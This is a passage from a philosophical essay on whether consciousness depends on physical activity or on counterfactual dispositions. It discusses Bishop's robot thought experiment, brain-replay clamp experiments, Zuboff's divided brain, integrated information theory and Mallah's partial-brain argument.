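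Chalmers answers the direct claim by arguing that every physical basis for experience is puzzling. It may be hard to see how the ability to respond to other inputs could affect experience, but it is just as hard to see how the firing of neurons could. He thinks only a contingent law connects experience with the physical world, and he sees little difficulty in supposing that the law concerns dispositions. This makes the dispositional view possible. He thinks it is true because of the arguments for organizational invariance and the intuition that the preprogrammed humanoid is not conscious. That intuition may be less reliable than it looks, because it is easy to picture a puppet with programmed movements, whereas the system in Chalmers's example goes through a whole series of brain states. It is closer to the woman whose visual cortex replays a recording.

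### Whether an unused path makes a physical difference

Two programs can leave a machine in the same state after every step without doing the same thing. *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* (2016) gives an example in which program A applies "or" to two registers and program B applies "and". If the registers hold the same value, true or false, both programs produce that value. Their results would have differed only if the registers had differed. But a processor may use different circuits for "or" and "and", so the physical activity could differ even when the results match.

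Bishop's deletions raise the same problem. Suppose part of the robot's program is:

1. Read the frame store.
2. If it shows red, go to line 3. Otherwise go to line 5.
3. Say "red".
4. Go to line 1.
5. Say "not red".
6. Go to line 1.

With a red square in view, the robot repeats lines 1 to 4 and never reaches lines 5 and 6. There are at least two ways to delete the path it does not take:

| Program | What it does with a red square | What it would do with a green square |
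|---|---|---|
| Complete | Tests the colour, says "red" | Tests the colour, says "not red" |
| Line 2 becomes "Go to line 3" | Says "red" without a test | Says "red" without a test |
| Lines 5 and 6 are blank | Tests the colour, says "red" | Tests the colour, then stops |

Bishop means the second program, in which a plain instruction replaces the branching one. Ron Chrisley objected to this at a conference in Tucson in 2006. As Bishop reports it, each deletion also removes a test that the robot actually carried out. So neighbouring robots differ in what they do, and Maudlin's principle no longer implies that they have the same experience.

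Bishop replies with an argument about compilers, the software that translates a program into instructions for a processor. Many compilers save time by removing tests whose result they can compute in advance. A test of whether 11 is greater than 10 always succeeds, so the compiler replaces it with an instruction to carry on. Bishop describes four robots with the same software. Robot A has a working light sensor and sees a red card. A red light shines permanently on robot B's sensor. Robot C's sensor is faulty and always registers red, and engineers have wired robot D's memory so that it always holds the value for red. Bishop thinks that if A experiences red then so do the others, because their software does exactly the same thing. But an optimizing compiler could remove the test from D's program. If the test mattered to D's experience, he says, that experience would depend on which compiler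 the engineers had used, which he considers absurd.

Even on the view that experience depends on activity, it is not absurd that the choice of compiler could change a robot's experience. If the robot can only ever receive the value for red, a thorough enough compiler could work out everything the robot will ever say and replace the whole program with a list of those remarks. The processor would then do very little of what it did before, so anyone who holds the activity view should expect the experience to change.

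Bishop could avoid Chrisley's objection more easily by using the third program. The engineer leaves every test in place and blanks only the lines that the robot never reaches. Each robot in the series then carries out the same steps, including the tests. Unlike Bishop's R2, which would say "red" if shown a green square, the last robot would stop. But it too can complete only one run, and it has lost nearly all its ability to respond to anything else. If Maudlin's principle is true, this robot has the same experience as R1.

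In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma count only the counterfactuals that active parts carry, so they would presumably treat the two methods differently. Blanking the lines would remove nothing that counts, because nothing reads them during the run, but removing the test would, because the test is active.

The robots still differ physically when the engineer only blanks lines, because the memory cells that held lines 5 and 6 now hold something else throughout the run. In his talk *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness* (2006), Chrisley argues more generally that two systems cannot differ in what they would do unless they also differ in some of their actual properties.

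A program branch that never executes can still make a physical difference to the robot. Deleting it leaves the robot's activity the same only if the engineer deletes carefully. Chrisley understands Bishop to be arguing that functionalists who appeal to counterfactuals must give up physicalism, because they let experience vary when nothing physical does. That doesn't follow, because a physicalist can say that experience depends on the robot's whole physical state, including memory that the processor is not reading. She does have to give up the narrower claim that experience depends only on activity, which many people find attractive for the reasons Maudlin gives.

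### Experience and expectation

Chrisley accepts that experience depends on states the system never enters. He thinks this is no stranger than ordinary causal explanation, which also depends on counterfactuals. For example, saying that a fuse blew because the current was too high implies that it would not have blown at a lower current.

He also argues that Bishop's reasoning is too strong, because if it worked, computational states could not explain anything, including what computers do. An engineer could take a pocket calculator that is adding two and two and delete all the paths it does not use for this sum, one at a time, until it displayed 4 whatever keys anyone pressed. By Bishop's reasoning, no deletion makes a difference, so the final device is adding just as much as the calculator was. But the fact that the calculator was adding was supposed to explain why it displayed 4.

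Bishop could reply that whether a device adds may depend on what it would do with other numbers, whereas whether it feels something seems to depend on what is happening in it now. This is close to what Maudlin says about toothaches. The calculator example therefore shows that "each deletion removes only something unused" is a bad argument in general, and that Bishop needs a special reason to trust it for experience, but not that R2 lacks experience.

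Chrisley offers some reason to think that experience is less different than it seems. He draws on Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë's sensorimotor theory of perception, which holds that what a person sees depends partly on how her sensations would change if she moved. Chrisley interprets expecting a certain sensation from a certain movement as being disposed to produce the computational state that corresponds to that sensation. Someone looking at a mug, for example, sees it as a solid object with a back, although only the front affects her eyes. If the experience of solidity consists partly in such dispositions, deleting the unused ones would make the mug look different, or at least less like a mug.

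This begins to explain how an experience could depend on a capacity, which an appeal to bridges and girders does not. Seeing a solid object plausibly involves expectations, but it is harder to say which expectations make up a toothache or the redness of a square. A supporter of the activity view could also say that the brain actively represents the back of the mug while the person looks at the front. The expectations would then be part of the run, and deleting unused paths would not remove them.

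Correlates of consciousness are the brain states that go with particular experiences. Chrisley says that if computationalism is true, researchers will fail to find them as long as they consider only what is occurring in the brain at the time and ignore its dispositions. Two brains could match in every recorded spike but differ in experience, and their owners' reports would not reveal the difference.

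### From the robot to the rock

Requiring a system to respond correctly to other inputs rules out the claim that rocks run programs. Bartlett's *Computational Theories of Conscious Experience* (2012) describes Maudlin and Bishop's argument that this requirement conflicts with the intuitive idea that experience depends on physical activity. Klein hoped to respect that idea without accepting panpsychism, by basing computation on the intrinsic dispositions of active material, but Bartlett argues that this attempt fails.

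But the difficulty is serious only if dropping the counterfactual requirement really implies that rocks have experiences. Suppose Bishop is right that R2 sees red. The best reason to believe this is that R2's physical activity is the same as R1's, or nearly the same. That reason does not apply to a rock, whose physical activity is nothing like R1's. To extend his conclusion to the rock, Bishop has to say that experience depends only on the sequence of computational states used to label the rock's physical states, even though his argument about deleting the branches treats experience as depending on physical activity.

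Turing's point about hardware does not supply the missing step in the argument. Hardware seems not to matter because very different machines can run the same program, and running a program includes being able to respond correctly to inputs the machine does not actually receive. R2 no longer runs R1's program in that sense. If R2 is conscious anyway, its experience may well depend on its hardware.

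A person who accepts R2 can point to several differences between it and a rock. When R2 says "red" for the hundredth time, its processor does the same kind of thing as it did the first time. In the rock, the states that share a label may have nothing else in common. R2 also has separate registers for separate pieces of information, but this is a smaller difference than it appears, because somebody could pick three regions of a rock, one for each unit of the small network, and label the states of each region with the history of its unit. If A went 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, then the first region's first five states stand for those values in that order. The rock then matches the entire table of the run.

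The rock lacks the right causal connection between its regions. In the network, B comes on because A was on, but the regions of the rock labelled A and B are not connected in this way. Explaining "because" may require counterfactuals, since saying that A caused B to come on partly means that B would otherwise have stayed off. But these counterfactuals are about steps that the network actually takes, so they do not require idle machinery for every other input. One could therefore hold that experience depends on what happens and what causes it, and that R2 may have experiences but rocks do not. This view would have to look closely at how the engineer made the deletions, since only a robot that still tests the colour says "red" because the square is red.

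Bishop also supports his claim about rocks by arguing that computation is always relative to an observer. He describes an electronic component with two inputs and one output. The output is at 5 volts if both inputs are at 5 volts, and at 0 volts otherwise. The component computes "and" if 5 volts stands for "true", and "or" if 0 volts does.

The example is correct, but both labellings hold for all four combinations of inputs. The component's pattern of causal dependence is the same under both, and functionalists like Chalmers say that experience accompanies that pattern. Putnam's labels for a rock fit only one run and correspond to no such pattern. *From Maps to Metabolism* concludes that we have no grounds for calling a system conscious just because we can interpret it as computing something. Chalmers could agree, because by his definition such an interpretation is not enough to make the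 system compute.

Accepting that R2 sees red would still be a problem for some functionalists. R2 lacks R1's functional organization, so that organization could not be necessary for seeing red, and seeing red could not simply consist in having it. The principle of organizational invariance could still be true, because it requires only that functional isomorphs have the same experiences, and R1 and R2 are not isomorphs. *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* makes the corresponding point about programs. If experience depends on computation, two programs that would respond alike to every input produce the same experience, but nothing follows about two programs that merely go through the same states in one run.

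## A brain made to replay its own recorded activity

Bishop's engineer deletes parts of a robot's program so that only one run is possible. Replaying a recording could restrict a living brain in the same way without removing anything. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022), in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, imagine researchers recording every neuron in a woman's brain while she sees a green light, then forcing each neuron to repeat its recorded activity. They use the case to test the hypothesis that the firing of neurons causes consciousness. A neuron fires by producing an action potential, a brief electrical pulse that travels along its output fibre towards other cells.

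### How a clamp takes over a neuron

The experiment extends a standard laboratory technique, the voltage clamp. The experimenter chooses a target, called the command voltage, for the voltage across a neuron's membrane. An amplifier measures the actual voltage and injects whatever current will bring it to the target. In an action potential clamp, the command voltage is a recording of an earlier action potential, so the neuron repeats the recorded pulse.

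Researchers have replayed a nerve cell's recorded activity at the squid's giant synapse, a junction between two nerve cells. They recorded a voltage pulse in the cell that sends the signal and later made that cell's voltage follow the recording. The receiving cell's response was "virtually indistinguishable" from its response to the original pulse.

Replaying the activity of a whole human brain is far beyond current technology. The largest electrode array that Gidon and colleagues mention has 65,536 channels, or about one for every 1.3 million neurons in a human brain. According to *Testing the role of spontaneous activity in visuospatial perception with patterned optogenetics* (2025), researchers cannot perturb neural activity precisely in human experiments, but they can in animals by making neurons sensitive to light.

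One might expect the forced activity to add to the signals that neurons already receive from each other and throw the brain into confusion. This would happen if the electrodes simply delivered a fixed extra current. But the clamp's current depends on the difference between the neuron's voltage and the recording. Suppose that a neuron needs 10 units of current at some moment to follow the recording:

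| Current from other neurons | Current from the clamp | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 13 | −3 | 10 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 |

The neuron does the same thing in every case. Its connections still carry signals, but it would follow the recording whatever those signals were.

### Three steps towards a scattered brain

During the recording, the participant presses a button to report that she sees the green light. Gidon and colleagues then change her brain in three steps and ask after each step whether she still experiences green.

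In Step 1, they replay the recording into all her neurons. The neurons that control her hand fire as before, so she presses the button again. The replay controller now makes each neuron fire at its recorded time, whereas in the original run the neurons made one another fire. Anyone who thinks she doesn't experience green during the replay must reject the hypothesis, because on their view the same firing has occurred without the experience.

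In Step 2, the researchers disconnect the neurons from each other. They have already replaced the receptors at her synapses with versions that light can block, and they now shine the light. Each pulse still releases chemical messengers, but these no longer affect the next neuron. The clamps keep every neuron firing on time. The researchers leave the connections to the spinal cord intact, so she presses the button again. Someone who thinks her experience survived the replay but not this step has to explain what the synapses contribute besides making neurons fire. Gidon and colleagues suggest it would have to be something in the synapses' biochemistry.

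In Step 3, surgeons cut her visual cortex free, leave it in place for one replay and take it out for the next. Researchers already keep tissue from epilepsy operations alive for a couple of days, so this has some precedent. If her experience ends at the cut, it is unclear why cutting the connections should matter when blocking every synapse did not. If it ends only when the tissue moves away, then experience depends on the distance between brain regions, and perhaps on the size of the brain. If it survives both, further cuts should make no difference either, and single neurons scattered across the world, each firing on schedule, would together see green.

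The same steps apply to hypotheses about other processes, such as calcium levels, the release of chemical messengers or the activity of glial cells. The researchers would record and replay those processes too.

Gidon and colleagues think that someone who accepts the replay has little reason to stop at the blocked synapses, because the replay had already removed the neurons' influence on each other. This is not quite right if the replay uses a voltage clamp. As the table shows, a clamp may supply very little current while the synapses work, but it has to supply all of it once they are blocked. In the simulation in *Does neural computation feel like something?*, a later paper by the same three researchers, the clamp replaced only the missing input from the eyes when there was no light, and the five neurons went on driving each other. So someone who thinks that experience requires neurons to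 actually drive each other could accept Step 1 and reject Step 2. She would have to say that one neuron can cause another to fire even when the clamp would have made it fire anyway.

Many people seem to doubt that the experience would continue once the synapses are blocked. The blog post *How much can we change the causality of the brain and keep consciousness?* reports a Twitter poll by Anna Schapiro about a similar case, in which a person waves to herself in a mirror for 30 seconds and her recorded brain activity is then replayed. About 70 percent of respondents thought that she would see herself waving during the replay. The largest drop, to 28 percent, came when the synapses were blocked. The figure was 24 percent when the neurons were in laboratories around the world, and 11 percent when a mistake about time zones also put the firings in the wrong order. An online poll is weak evidence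 about anything beyond its respondents' views.

The blogger would stop there too. He takes his reason from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who asks what happens after information has supposedly become conscious. Memories probably depend on changes in the strength of synapses, so a person with blocked synapses would remember nothing of the replay. The blogger doubts that something that cannot change her is an experience. But people can forget experiences they did have, and an experience that leaves no memory might still have been painful at the time.

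His other point is harder to answer. During the replay, the participant's behaviour and brain scans come from the recording, so they cannot show whether she is conscious. Gidon and colleagues call the experiment a "decisive strategy" for finding out whether experience depends on activity or on cause and effect between neurons. She might remember seeing green after Step 1, which would be some evidence that she experienced it, but the forced firing could perhaps leave that memory even if she had experienced nothing.

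### A clamp that injects no current

The 2025 simulation is about whether the right computation is enough for consciousness. When the researchers replayed the green recording under green light, the clamp had nothing to supply. When they replayed it under red light, which switches on only one of the network's two input nodes, the clamp supplied only what the other node would have sent under green light.

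They distinguish a clamp that is switched off from one that is switched on but has nothing to correct. The network's activity is the same in both cases, but only the switched-on clamp prevents the network from responding in any other way. If experience depends on the computation, switching on a device that never injects current could alter or end experience. They call such a device a counterfactual eraser. The idle clamp would have prevented the correct responses to other inputs, whereas Maudlin's idle copies of Klara would have produced them.

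A computationalist might reply that the clamp is not idle, since it measures every neuron at every moment. But the equipment that made the original recording also measured every neuron, and nobody thinks this changed what the participant saw.

Harry Frankfurt used a similar device in 1969 to argue about moral responsibility. The device would force a man called Jones to commit an immoral act if he wavered. Jones doesn't waver, and Frankfurt concludes that he is responsible even though he could not have done otherwise. *Does neural computation feel like something?* adds that if the device were a counterfactual eraser, a computationalist might have to accept that Jones acted voluntarily with little or no consciousness.

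The three researchers suggest that experience might depend instead on "natural counterfactuals", which are built into the brain's composition, structure and dynamics. An external clamp would not change these. The proposal resembles Klein's reply to Maudlin. Damage inside a silent neuron is still a problem, as rust inside a register was, because it would remove a natural counterfactual without changing the run.

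### Zuboff's brain in a billion baths

Gidon and colleagues present their experiment as a return to *The Story of a Brain*, Arnold Zuboff's 1981 philosophical tale about a young man whose body is rotting away. His scientist friends keep his brain in a nutrient bath and give it the firing patterns that go with pleasant experiences. Then a drunken watchman splits the brain in two.

Wires between the halves would deliver the signals slightly late and garble the pattern, and radio is too slow as well. So the friends fit each half with a cartridge that plays the boundary signals from a stored list of the impulses the other half would have sent. The halves can now sit in different laboratories and even run on different days. More and more people want to help, so the friends divide the brain further. Ten centuries later, each neuron has its own bath, cartridge and operator.

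Cassander, one of the friends, objects throughout. He accepts that a brain can do without its body, because a body is only part of how experiences usually come about. But he asks whether closeness between the halves, and then causal connection between them, might be essential to the experience itself. The others always reply by asking what difference this would make to the neurons.

The project collapses when two operators, both called Spoilar, take this reply seriously. The first, who has just replaced a worn-out neuron with another of the same kind, realizes that one neuron could stand in for all others of its kind by firing repeatedly. He also realizes that if neurons cannot register the order of their firings, one firing of each kind would be enough for every experience, and neurons in ordinary heads already provide that. The second notices that the operators' own heads contain all the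 firings that any pattern requires at a given moment. If closeness and causal connection don't matter, every experience is already occurring without the baths.

Spoilar then applies this to himself. He believes in neurons because of his experiences, but scattered firings unrelated to any brain he has read about might be producing those experiences. So unless Cassander is at least partly right, the theory that experience depends only on neural firing undermines its own evidence.

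In the replay experiment, neurons still fire on schedule, but Zuboff argues that the same reasoning makes the schedule and the recording unnecessary. His conclusion is close to Bishop's claim about rocks, but he reaches it with real neural firing and no labels. He also shows how much depends on what neurons could detect. Suppose two tape recorders in separate rooms each play one side of an old telephone call. Neither machine can detect that it is not connected to the other, but no conversation is taking place. If experience is like a conversation in this respect, it could depend on causal connections whose absence no neuron would detect.

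### What theories of consciousness imply for replay

Gidon and colleagues go through the main scientific theories and ask at which step each would have the participant lose her experience of green:

| Theory | What experience depends on | When the experience is lost, on their reading |
|---|---|---|
| Crick and Koch's theory | Firing of particular neurons | At no step |
| Recurrent processing | Feedback between areas of the cortex | At no step |
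| Global neuronal workspace | Broadcasting information across the brain | No clear reason for loss at any step |
| Higher-order theories | Higher-order processing of the brain's own states | No clear reason for loss at any step |
| Electromagnetic field theories | The brain's electromagnetic field | Possibly when surgeons remove the visual cortex |
| Integrated information theory | What the parts of a system can do to each other | As soon as the replay begins |

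They also discuss their own theory, which ties consciousness to the way certain cortical neurons combine signals from different branches. A clamp at the cell body bypasses those branches, and they conclude that the theory doesn't determine whether a brain replaying its activity would be conscious. Searle's approach doesn't determine this either, because he does not specify which causal powers of the brain matter.

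Supporters of these theories might read them differently. Broadcasting normally means that one region sends information and others receive it. With the synapses blocked, the other regions fire as though they had received a message, but no region has sent them one. A workspace theorist could therefore deny that any broadcast has occurred, and Victor Lamme, who proposed recurrent processing theory, could likewise deny that any feedback has. Gidon and colleagues ask whether requiring signals to actually be sent would be an ad hoc way of avoiding scattered brains. The requirement seems less ad hoc for these two theories, which are about communication, than for a theory about which neurons fire.

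They also compare the brain with other organs. If researchers replayed the activity of every muscle cell in a heart, the heart would still pump blood, even though its cells no longer influenced each other. A replayed stomach would still digest food. By analogy, a replayed brain should still produce experience. The comparison supports the activity view, but it assumes that experience is related to neural firing as pumping is to muscle contraction. Experience might instead require cells to influence each other, just as a telephone conversation requires the speakers to respond to each other and can't be recreated by playing recordings of both sides.

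Whether replayed brain activity produces consciousness would matter in the laboratory. *Does brain activity cause consciousness?* gives the example of replaying activity across an animal's whole brain to study severe pain. On some theories this would be as harmless as deep anaesthesia and on others it would cause agony, but the animal would show the same signs of pain either way.

### Why silent neurons count in integrated information theory

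The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) identifies consciousness with integrated information, or Φ (phi), the information that a system generates as a whole beyond what its parts generate separately. Cerullo (2015), in *The Problem with Phi*, quotes Tononi's comparison between a person and a photodiode, a simple light sensor. A photodiode that registers darkness rules out one alternative, while a person who sees a dark room also rules out every other scene she could have perceived. Identifying one of two equally likely states gives 1 bit of information, and identifying one of 1,024 gives 10 bits.

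The alternatives do not occur, so calculating Φ requires a table of what the system would do from each of its possible states. This is why neurons that never fire can contribute. Take two units, A and B, each of which copies the other one step late. Both are off now and were off before. There are four possible previous states, and the present state may or may not rule them out:

| Condition of the units | Previous states that could have led to "both off" | Information about the past |
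|---|---|---|
| Both work | 1 of 4 | 2 bits |
| B is broken and always off | 2 of 4 | 1 bit |
| A clamp keeps both off | 4 of 4 | 0 bits |

The activity is the same in every row. If B works, we can infer from its silence that A was off one step earlier, but we can't infer anything about A if B is broken.

The full calculation of Φ is much more complicated and also measures integration. When both units work, each depends on the other, so the information belongs to the pair. When B is broken, A still depends on B but B no longer depends on A. *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (Hanson and Walker, 2019) points out that the theory makes physical feedback necessary for consciousness. Under the theory, then, the pair with the broken unit would not be conscious.

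By the same reasoning, a brain could have high Φ while all its neurons were silent, as long as they could still affect each other. A replayed brain would have very low Φ even though every neuron fired as before. According to *Does neural computation feel like something?*, this holds even when the clamp injects no current, because Φ depends on what the neurons could do to each other, not on which event caused which. The three researchers treat the clamp as a constraint on the network rather than part of it, since it reacts much faster than a neuron and responds to small voltage changes rather than to pulses. They find the result counterintuitive but see no formal problem for IIT, which concerns what a system is, not what it does.

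So IIT is a dispositional view but not a functionalist one, because the dispositions that matter belong to the physical parts, whatever program they run. Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, reports Tononi and Christof Koch's view that a computer simulating a human brain, neuron by neuron and synapse by synapse, would experience nothing. Neurons have dense two-way connections, while each transistor in a conventional computer responds to only a few others, so in their view the machine breaks up into many small systems with very low Φ. Cerullo adds that Tononi and Koch would expect a device with connections and dynamics like the brain's to be conscious. Chips wired together like neurons might therefore meet IIT's conditions for consciousness, and replacing neurons with them, as Chalmers imagines, need not make experience fade.

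### Replacement arguments against the theory

Shanahan therefore changes the scenario so that tiny devices in the brain send each neuron's inputs to an external computer, which simulates the neuron and returns its output. As the computer takes over more neurons, it also takes over the connections between them, and the physical feedback gradually disappears. According to IIT, the person's consciousness should fade, although his behaviour stays the same.

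Shanahan imagines this happening to Tononi without his knowledge. The resulting Twin Tononi continues to defend IIT and insist that he is conscious. Then he sees a scan showing that his neurons are inactive and a computer is producing everything he says. He can doubt the scan, deny that he is conscious or give up his objection to functionalism. Shanahan expects him to give up the objection, and a defender of IIT would have to say that he is wrong to do so.

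This is awkward for the defender, but it doesn't show that Twin Tononi is conscious. The real Tononi would presumably react the same way to a convincing fake scan, and he would then be giving up his theory for a bad reason.

In another version, experimenters switch Tononi to the simulation, torture him and switch him back. He complains, though according to IIT he felt nothing at the time. They then offer him $10,000 to go through it again, and promise to erase the memory before they restore his neurons. If IIT is true, he will feel no pain and remember none. Shanahan bets that nobody would accept. He is probably right, but supporters of IIT might refuse only because they are not certain of it. Someone who gave the theory a 1 percent chance of being false could still think $10,000 too little.

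Shanahan's strongest argument concerns self-knowledge. If a person knows she is conscious, her consciousness should help cause her claim that she is. If IIT is right, her high Φ should therefore help cause that claim. But Tononi and his twin make the same claims through corresponding chains of cause and effect, and Shanahan argues that the value of Φ plays no part in either chain. He does not reject IIT altogether. He thinks a measure of integration could be useful to scientists who make no claim about what consciousness ultimately is.

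Cerullo imagines routing the computation by radio to a feed-forward program, which has no feedback loops. He argues that the subject's experience would fade, and that switching between her neurons and the program would make her qualia "dance", or change back and forth. He thinks this is especially damaging to IIT because the theory takes the unity of experience as an axiom.

Cerullo's version is weaker than Shanahan's in two ways. First, he says the subject would be aware of the fading but unable to report it, which is how Searle describes his patient. Chalmers's reply to Searle applies here too, since nothing in the system would support the new belief. Second, a feed-forward program could give the right outputs without preserving the brain's internal organization. The subject might then not be a functional isomorph of the original person, so it is less certain that she would have the same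 beliefs. This objection is harder to raise against Shanahan's version, in which the computer simulates every neuron and its connections.

Cerullo also questions why the alternatives that a system rules out should matter. He invents a rival theory in which consciousness depends on information travelling in loops. Like IIT, this theory can explain why cutting the connection between the hemispheres seems to produce two conscious systems, and why removing the cerebellum hardly affects consciousness, and it does so equally well. If he is right, this evidence does not particularly support what IIT implies about replay.

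Tononi has defended the theory's strange consequences in a debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who showed that a large enough grid of simple logic gates would have more Φ than a human brain. Tononi agreed and said such a grid could be conscious. He argued that common sense cannot overrule a fundamental theory of consciousness, and that people need such a theory for the cases where intuition is a poor guide.

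A defender could say the same about Twin Tononi, since the belief that nobody could be so wrong about his own experience is also an intuition. But this reply raises a problem for IIT, because Tononi and Koch start from the certainty that each person has about her own consciousness, and they need that certainty to be justified in Tononi but mistaken in his twin. They could say that the feedback that makes Tononi conscious also helps to cause his words, but the twin would offer the same explanation until he saw the scan.

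## Mallah's brain with parts removed and their signals supplied

In Zuboff's tale, each half of the divided brain gets the signals the other half would have sent, and both halves keep firing. Mallah (2009), in *The partial brain thought experiment*, asks what it would be like to be one part of a brain if the other part no longer existed. The manuscript has not been peer reviewed, and the online archive where Mallah deposited it lists it as an unpublished draft. He briefly restated the argument in 2011.

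Mallah thinks replacement parts are a distraction, because people start to wonder what they contribute. He therefore removes parts of the brain without replacing them.

### A brain that shrinks to nothing

His argument can be set out as follows:

1. Surgeons remove a small part of a conscious brain and supply the rest with the signals that the part would have sent. What remains works exactly as it would have in the intact brain.
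2. They repeat this until no brain is left.
3. At the end there is no experience, so experience cannot stay the same throughout the series.
4. It is implausible that removing one more small part would suddenly end all experience.
5. So there is less and less experience as the brain shrinks.
6. The remaining brain cannot notice this, because it does only what it would have done anyway. It loses a belief only when surgeons remove the part that supports that belief.
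7. So a conscious being can be wrong about how much it is experiencing.

The third step makes this case different from the earlier ones, because hardly anyone would say that experience survives the removal of the whole brain. Chalmers can say that it survives the replacement of neurons with silicon chips, and Bishop can say that it survives the loss of unused program branches.

Mallah describes the supplied signals only as highly specific and normally improbable, but their source matters. If an outside device calculated them from the rest of the brain's activity, the part would in effect have moved rather than disappeared, and a functionalist like Mallah would have no reason to think anything was missing. On his own view, the argument works only if the signals come from a recording or arise by chance.

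The fifth step is also weaker than it looks. Mogensen's holist, who thinks a headache is an experience only as part of a larger pattern of brain activity, could say that it gradually becomes indeterminate whether the remaining brain contains the right kind of pattern. Experience would then disappear without a sudden loss, but the person would never definitely have half of it.

### An addition with half the digits missing

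Mallah illustrates the argument with knowledge, which he finds easier to think about than consciousness. Someone adding in his head might think, "23 plus 45 equals 68. I didn't need to carry the one." Suppose surgeons remove the parts of his brain that handle the right-hand digits. He now thinks "2_ plus 4_ equals 6_", and still thinks he didn't need to carry the one. Mallah does not base this on any particular theory of how brains add.

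The rest of the calculation needs only one thing from the missing parts, which is whether to carry. Since 3 + 5 = 8, the answer is no, and the supplied signal is 0. The remaining brain works out 2 + 4 + 0 = 6. If the signal comes from a recording, it would have been wrong for some other sums:

| Sum | Correct carry | Intact brain | Partial brain with a recorded carry of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 + 45 (actual) | 0 | 68 | 6_ |
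| 27 + 45 | 1 | 72 | 6_ |

The blanks are there for the reader, and the man does not think of a number with a gap in it. He is as confident as before that he has added two two-digit numbers, but he is wrong, and he knows nothing about 3 plus 5.

The example works only if surgeons remove everything that uses the right-hand digits, including whatever would have made him say "eight". If they removed only the part that works out 3 + 5 and left the speech areas alone, the supplied signals would have to include the 8. He would then say "68" and presumably know the answer, although nothing in his head had worked out the 8.

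Mallah's main example about experience is more like this second version. Surgeons remove the visual system but leave the areas that form beliefs about experience, and he says the partial brain will wrongly believe it is experiencing vision. The remaining brain still receives the information that an apple is red. The addition example therefore shows how a brain could fail to notice a missing part, but it doesn't show that removing the visual system removes the experience of red.

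### Partial and faded experience

Mallah says that experience in his series becomes more and more partial instead of fading. Partial experience lacks some components while the rest is unchanged, whereas faded experience is dimmer throughout. The difference is easiest to see in Joe, the half-silicon man at the basketball game. Chalmers imagines him with faded experiences. If silicon contributes no experience and the surgeons replace the visual neurons first, he might have partial ones instead:

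| | Dave, with all his neurons | Joe, if experience fades | Joe, if experience is partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniforms | Bright red | Tepid pink | No visual experience |
| Crowd | Loud | A distant rumble | Loud |
| Headache | Throbbing | A mild twinge | Throbbing |

All three say the same things about the game.

Joe's experience as a whole could dwindle without anything in it becoming dim, since the uniforms could vanish from it while the crowd stayed just as loud. When Chalmers sets out the choice between sudden disappearance and fading, he assumes instead that bright experiences would stop being bright before they vanished, because otherwise they would vanish suddenly.

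Chalmers could ask the same question about each component. Suppose Joe's experience has 1,000 components, each dependent on its own 1,000 neurons, and surgeons finish with one component before starting the next. Either a component vanishes when they reach a particular neuron, or it fades as they work through its neurons. If it vanishes, Joe loses a thousandth of his experience at once. This is much less strange than losing all of it, but it is still a jump, and Chalmers objects to any jump in the basic laws connecting experience with the physical world. If it fades, at most one component is partly faded at any time. Mallah allows something like this, since he says the remaining consciousness might become fuzzier as parts go.

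Chalmers can choose the order in which the chips go in, so an opponent who relies on partial experience also has to account for a harder case, in which surgeons replace neurons chosen at random from the whole brain. By the halfway point, every component has lost about half of its neurons. All of Joe's experience might then be dim, or it might be coarse, like a newspaper photograph with half of its dots missing.

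Partial experience does make Joe's mistake less extreme. Faded Joe is wrong about everything he experiences, while Partial Joe is right about every experience he has and wrong only in thinking that he has others. Chalmers concedes that it may not be so implausible for a system with no experience to be wrong about its experience, because then there is nobody there to be wrong. Partial Joe, however, hears the crowd and has a headache while he insists that he can see, although his mistakes occur only where he has no experience.

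### Playback parts as missing parts

Mallah uses the partial brain to answer Bishop. He restates Bishop's argument with playback parts instead of deleted program branches, and says that for a computationalist, a brain with more and more playback parts is equivalent to a smaller and smaller partial brain. Experience would therefore become partial as playback parts were added, so the computationalist need not accept that it is preserved.

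This assumes that playback parts contribute nothing to experience, which anyone who holds the activity view would deny. On that view, the woman whose visual cortex replays a recording sees the apple normally. If surgeons removed the same neurons and supplied their signals, nothing would fire there and her experience could be incomplete. The rest of her brain would do the same thing in both cases, but this shows only that her reports would match.

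Mallah has shown that a computationalist can describe the intermediate robots without supposing that experience ends suddenly or that all of it grows dim. He also has an answer to anyone who thinks the robot would notice the loss. This is enough to stop Bishop from using Chalmers's argument, though it doesn't show that Bishop's final robot lacks experience.

Mallah's series does not refute Bishop's direct claim that unused program branches cannot matter to experience. Each of Mallah's operations removes a part that was active, while each of Bishop's deletions removes something that was doing nothing. Someone could easily think that only the loss of active parts affects experience.

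The two series also differ in how the losses spread. Bishop's engineer deletes one unused branch at a time, so every part of a robot halfway along may still respond correctly to some inputs but no longer to others. Such a robot has no clear division between working parts and missing ones. To apply the comparison, a computationalist has to say how much sensitivity a part can lose before it counts as missing.

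### Silicon parts as missing parts

People who think silicon cannot support experience can give the same reply. Mallah disagrees with them, but he points out that a determined opponent of functionalism could say that only the biological part of Joe's brain produces experience. Each chip would then leave a gap in Joe's experience, though the neurons around it would still receive the right signals. If a partial brain can be unaware of what it lacks, perhaps Joe can be too.

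The parallel is imperfect because Joe is a functional isomorph of Dave, so his mechanisms work normally in Chalmers's sense. A partial brain running on recorded signals is not an isomorph of anything like a healthy brain. It has lost whole regions, along with any beliefs they supported, and it would respond wrongly to a different scene or sum. Its mistakes resemble those of people with blindness denial, which Chalmers can attribute to brain damage.

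However, the surgeons can choose which parts to remove. If they remove only the visual system and leave every area involved in forming beliefs, the partial brain may make all the judgments about colour that Dave makes during the game. The supplied signals ensure this, just as the chips do in Joe. The partial brain lacks the right responses to scenes that do not occur, but it is not obvious why this should make its mistake about the actual scene easier to accept than Joe's.

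Mallah therefore weakens the intuition that such a mistake is absurd. The partial brain is a good example of what Schwitzgebel says introspection could miss, because we can know, without a theory of consciousness, that surgeons have removed the visual system. With a working silicon chip, only someone who already doubts that silicon can support consciousness will say that something similar is missing. The partial brain makes that position coherent but gives an undecided person no reason to adopt it.

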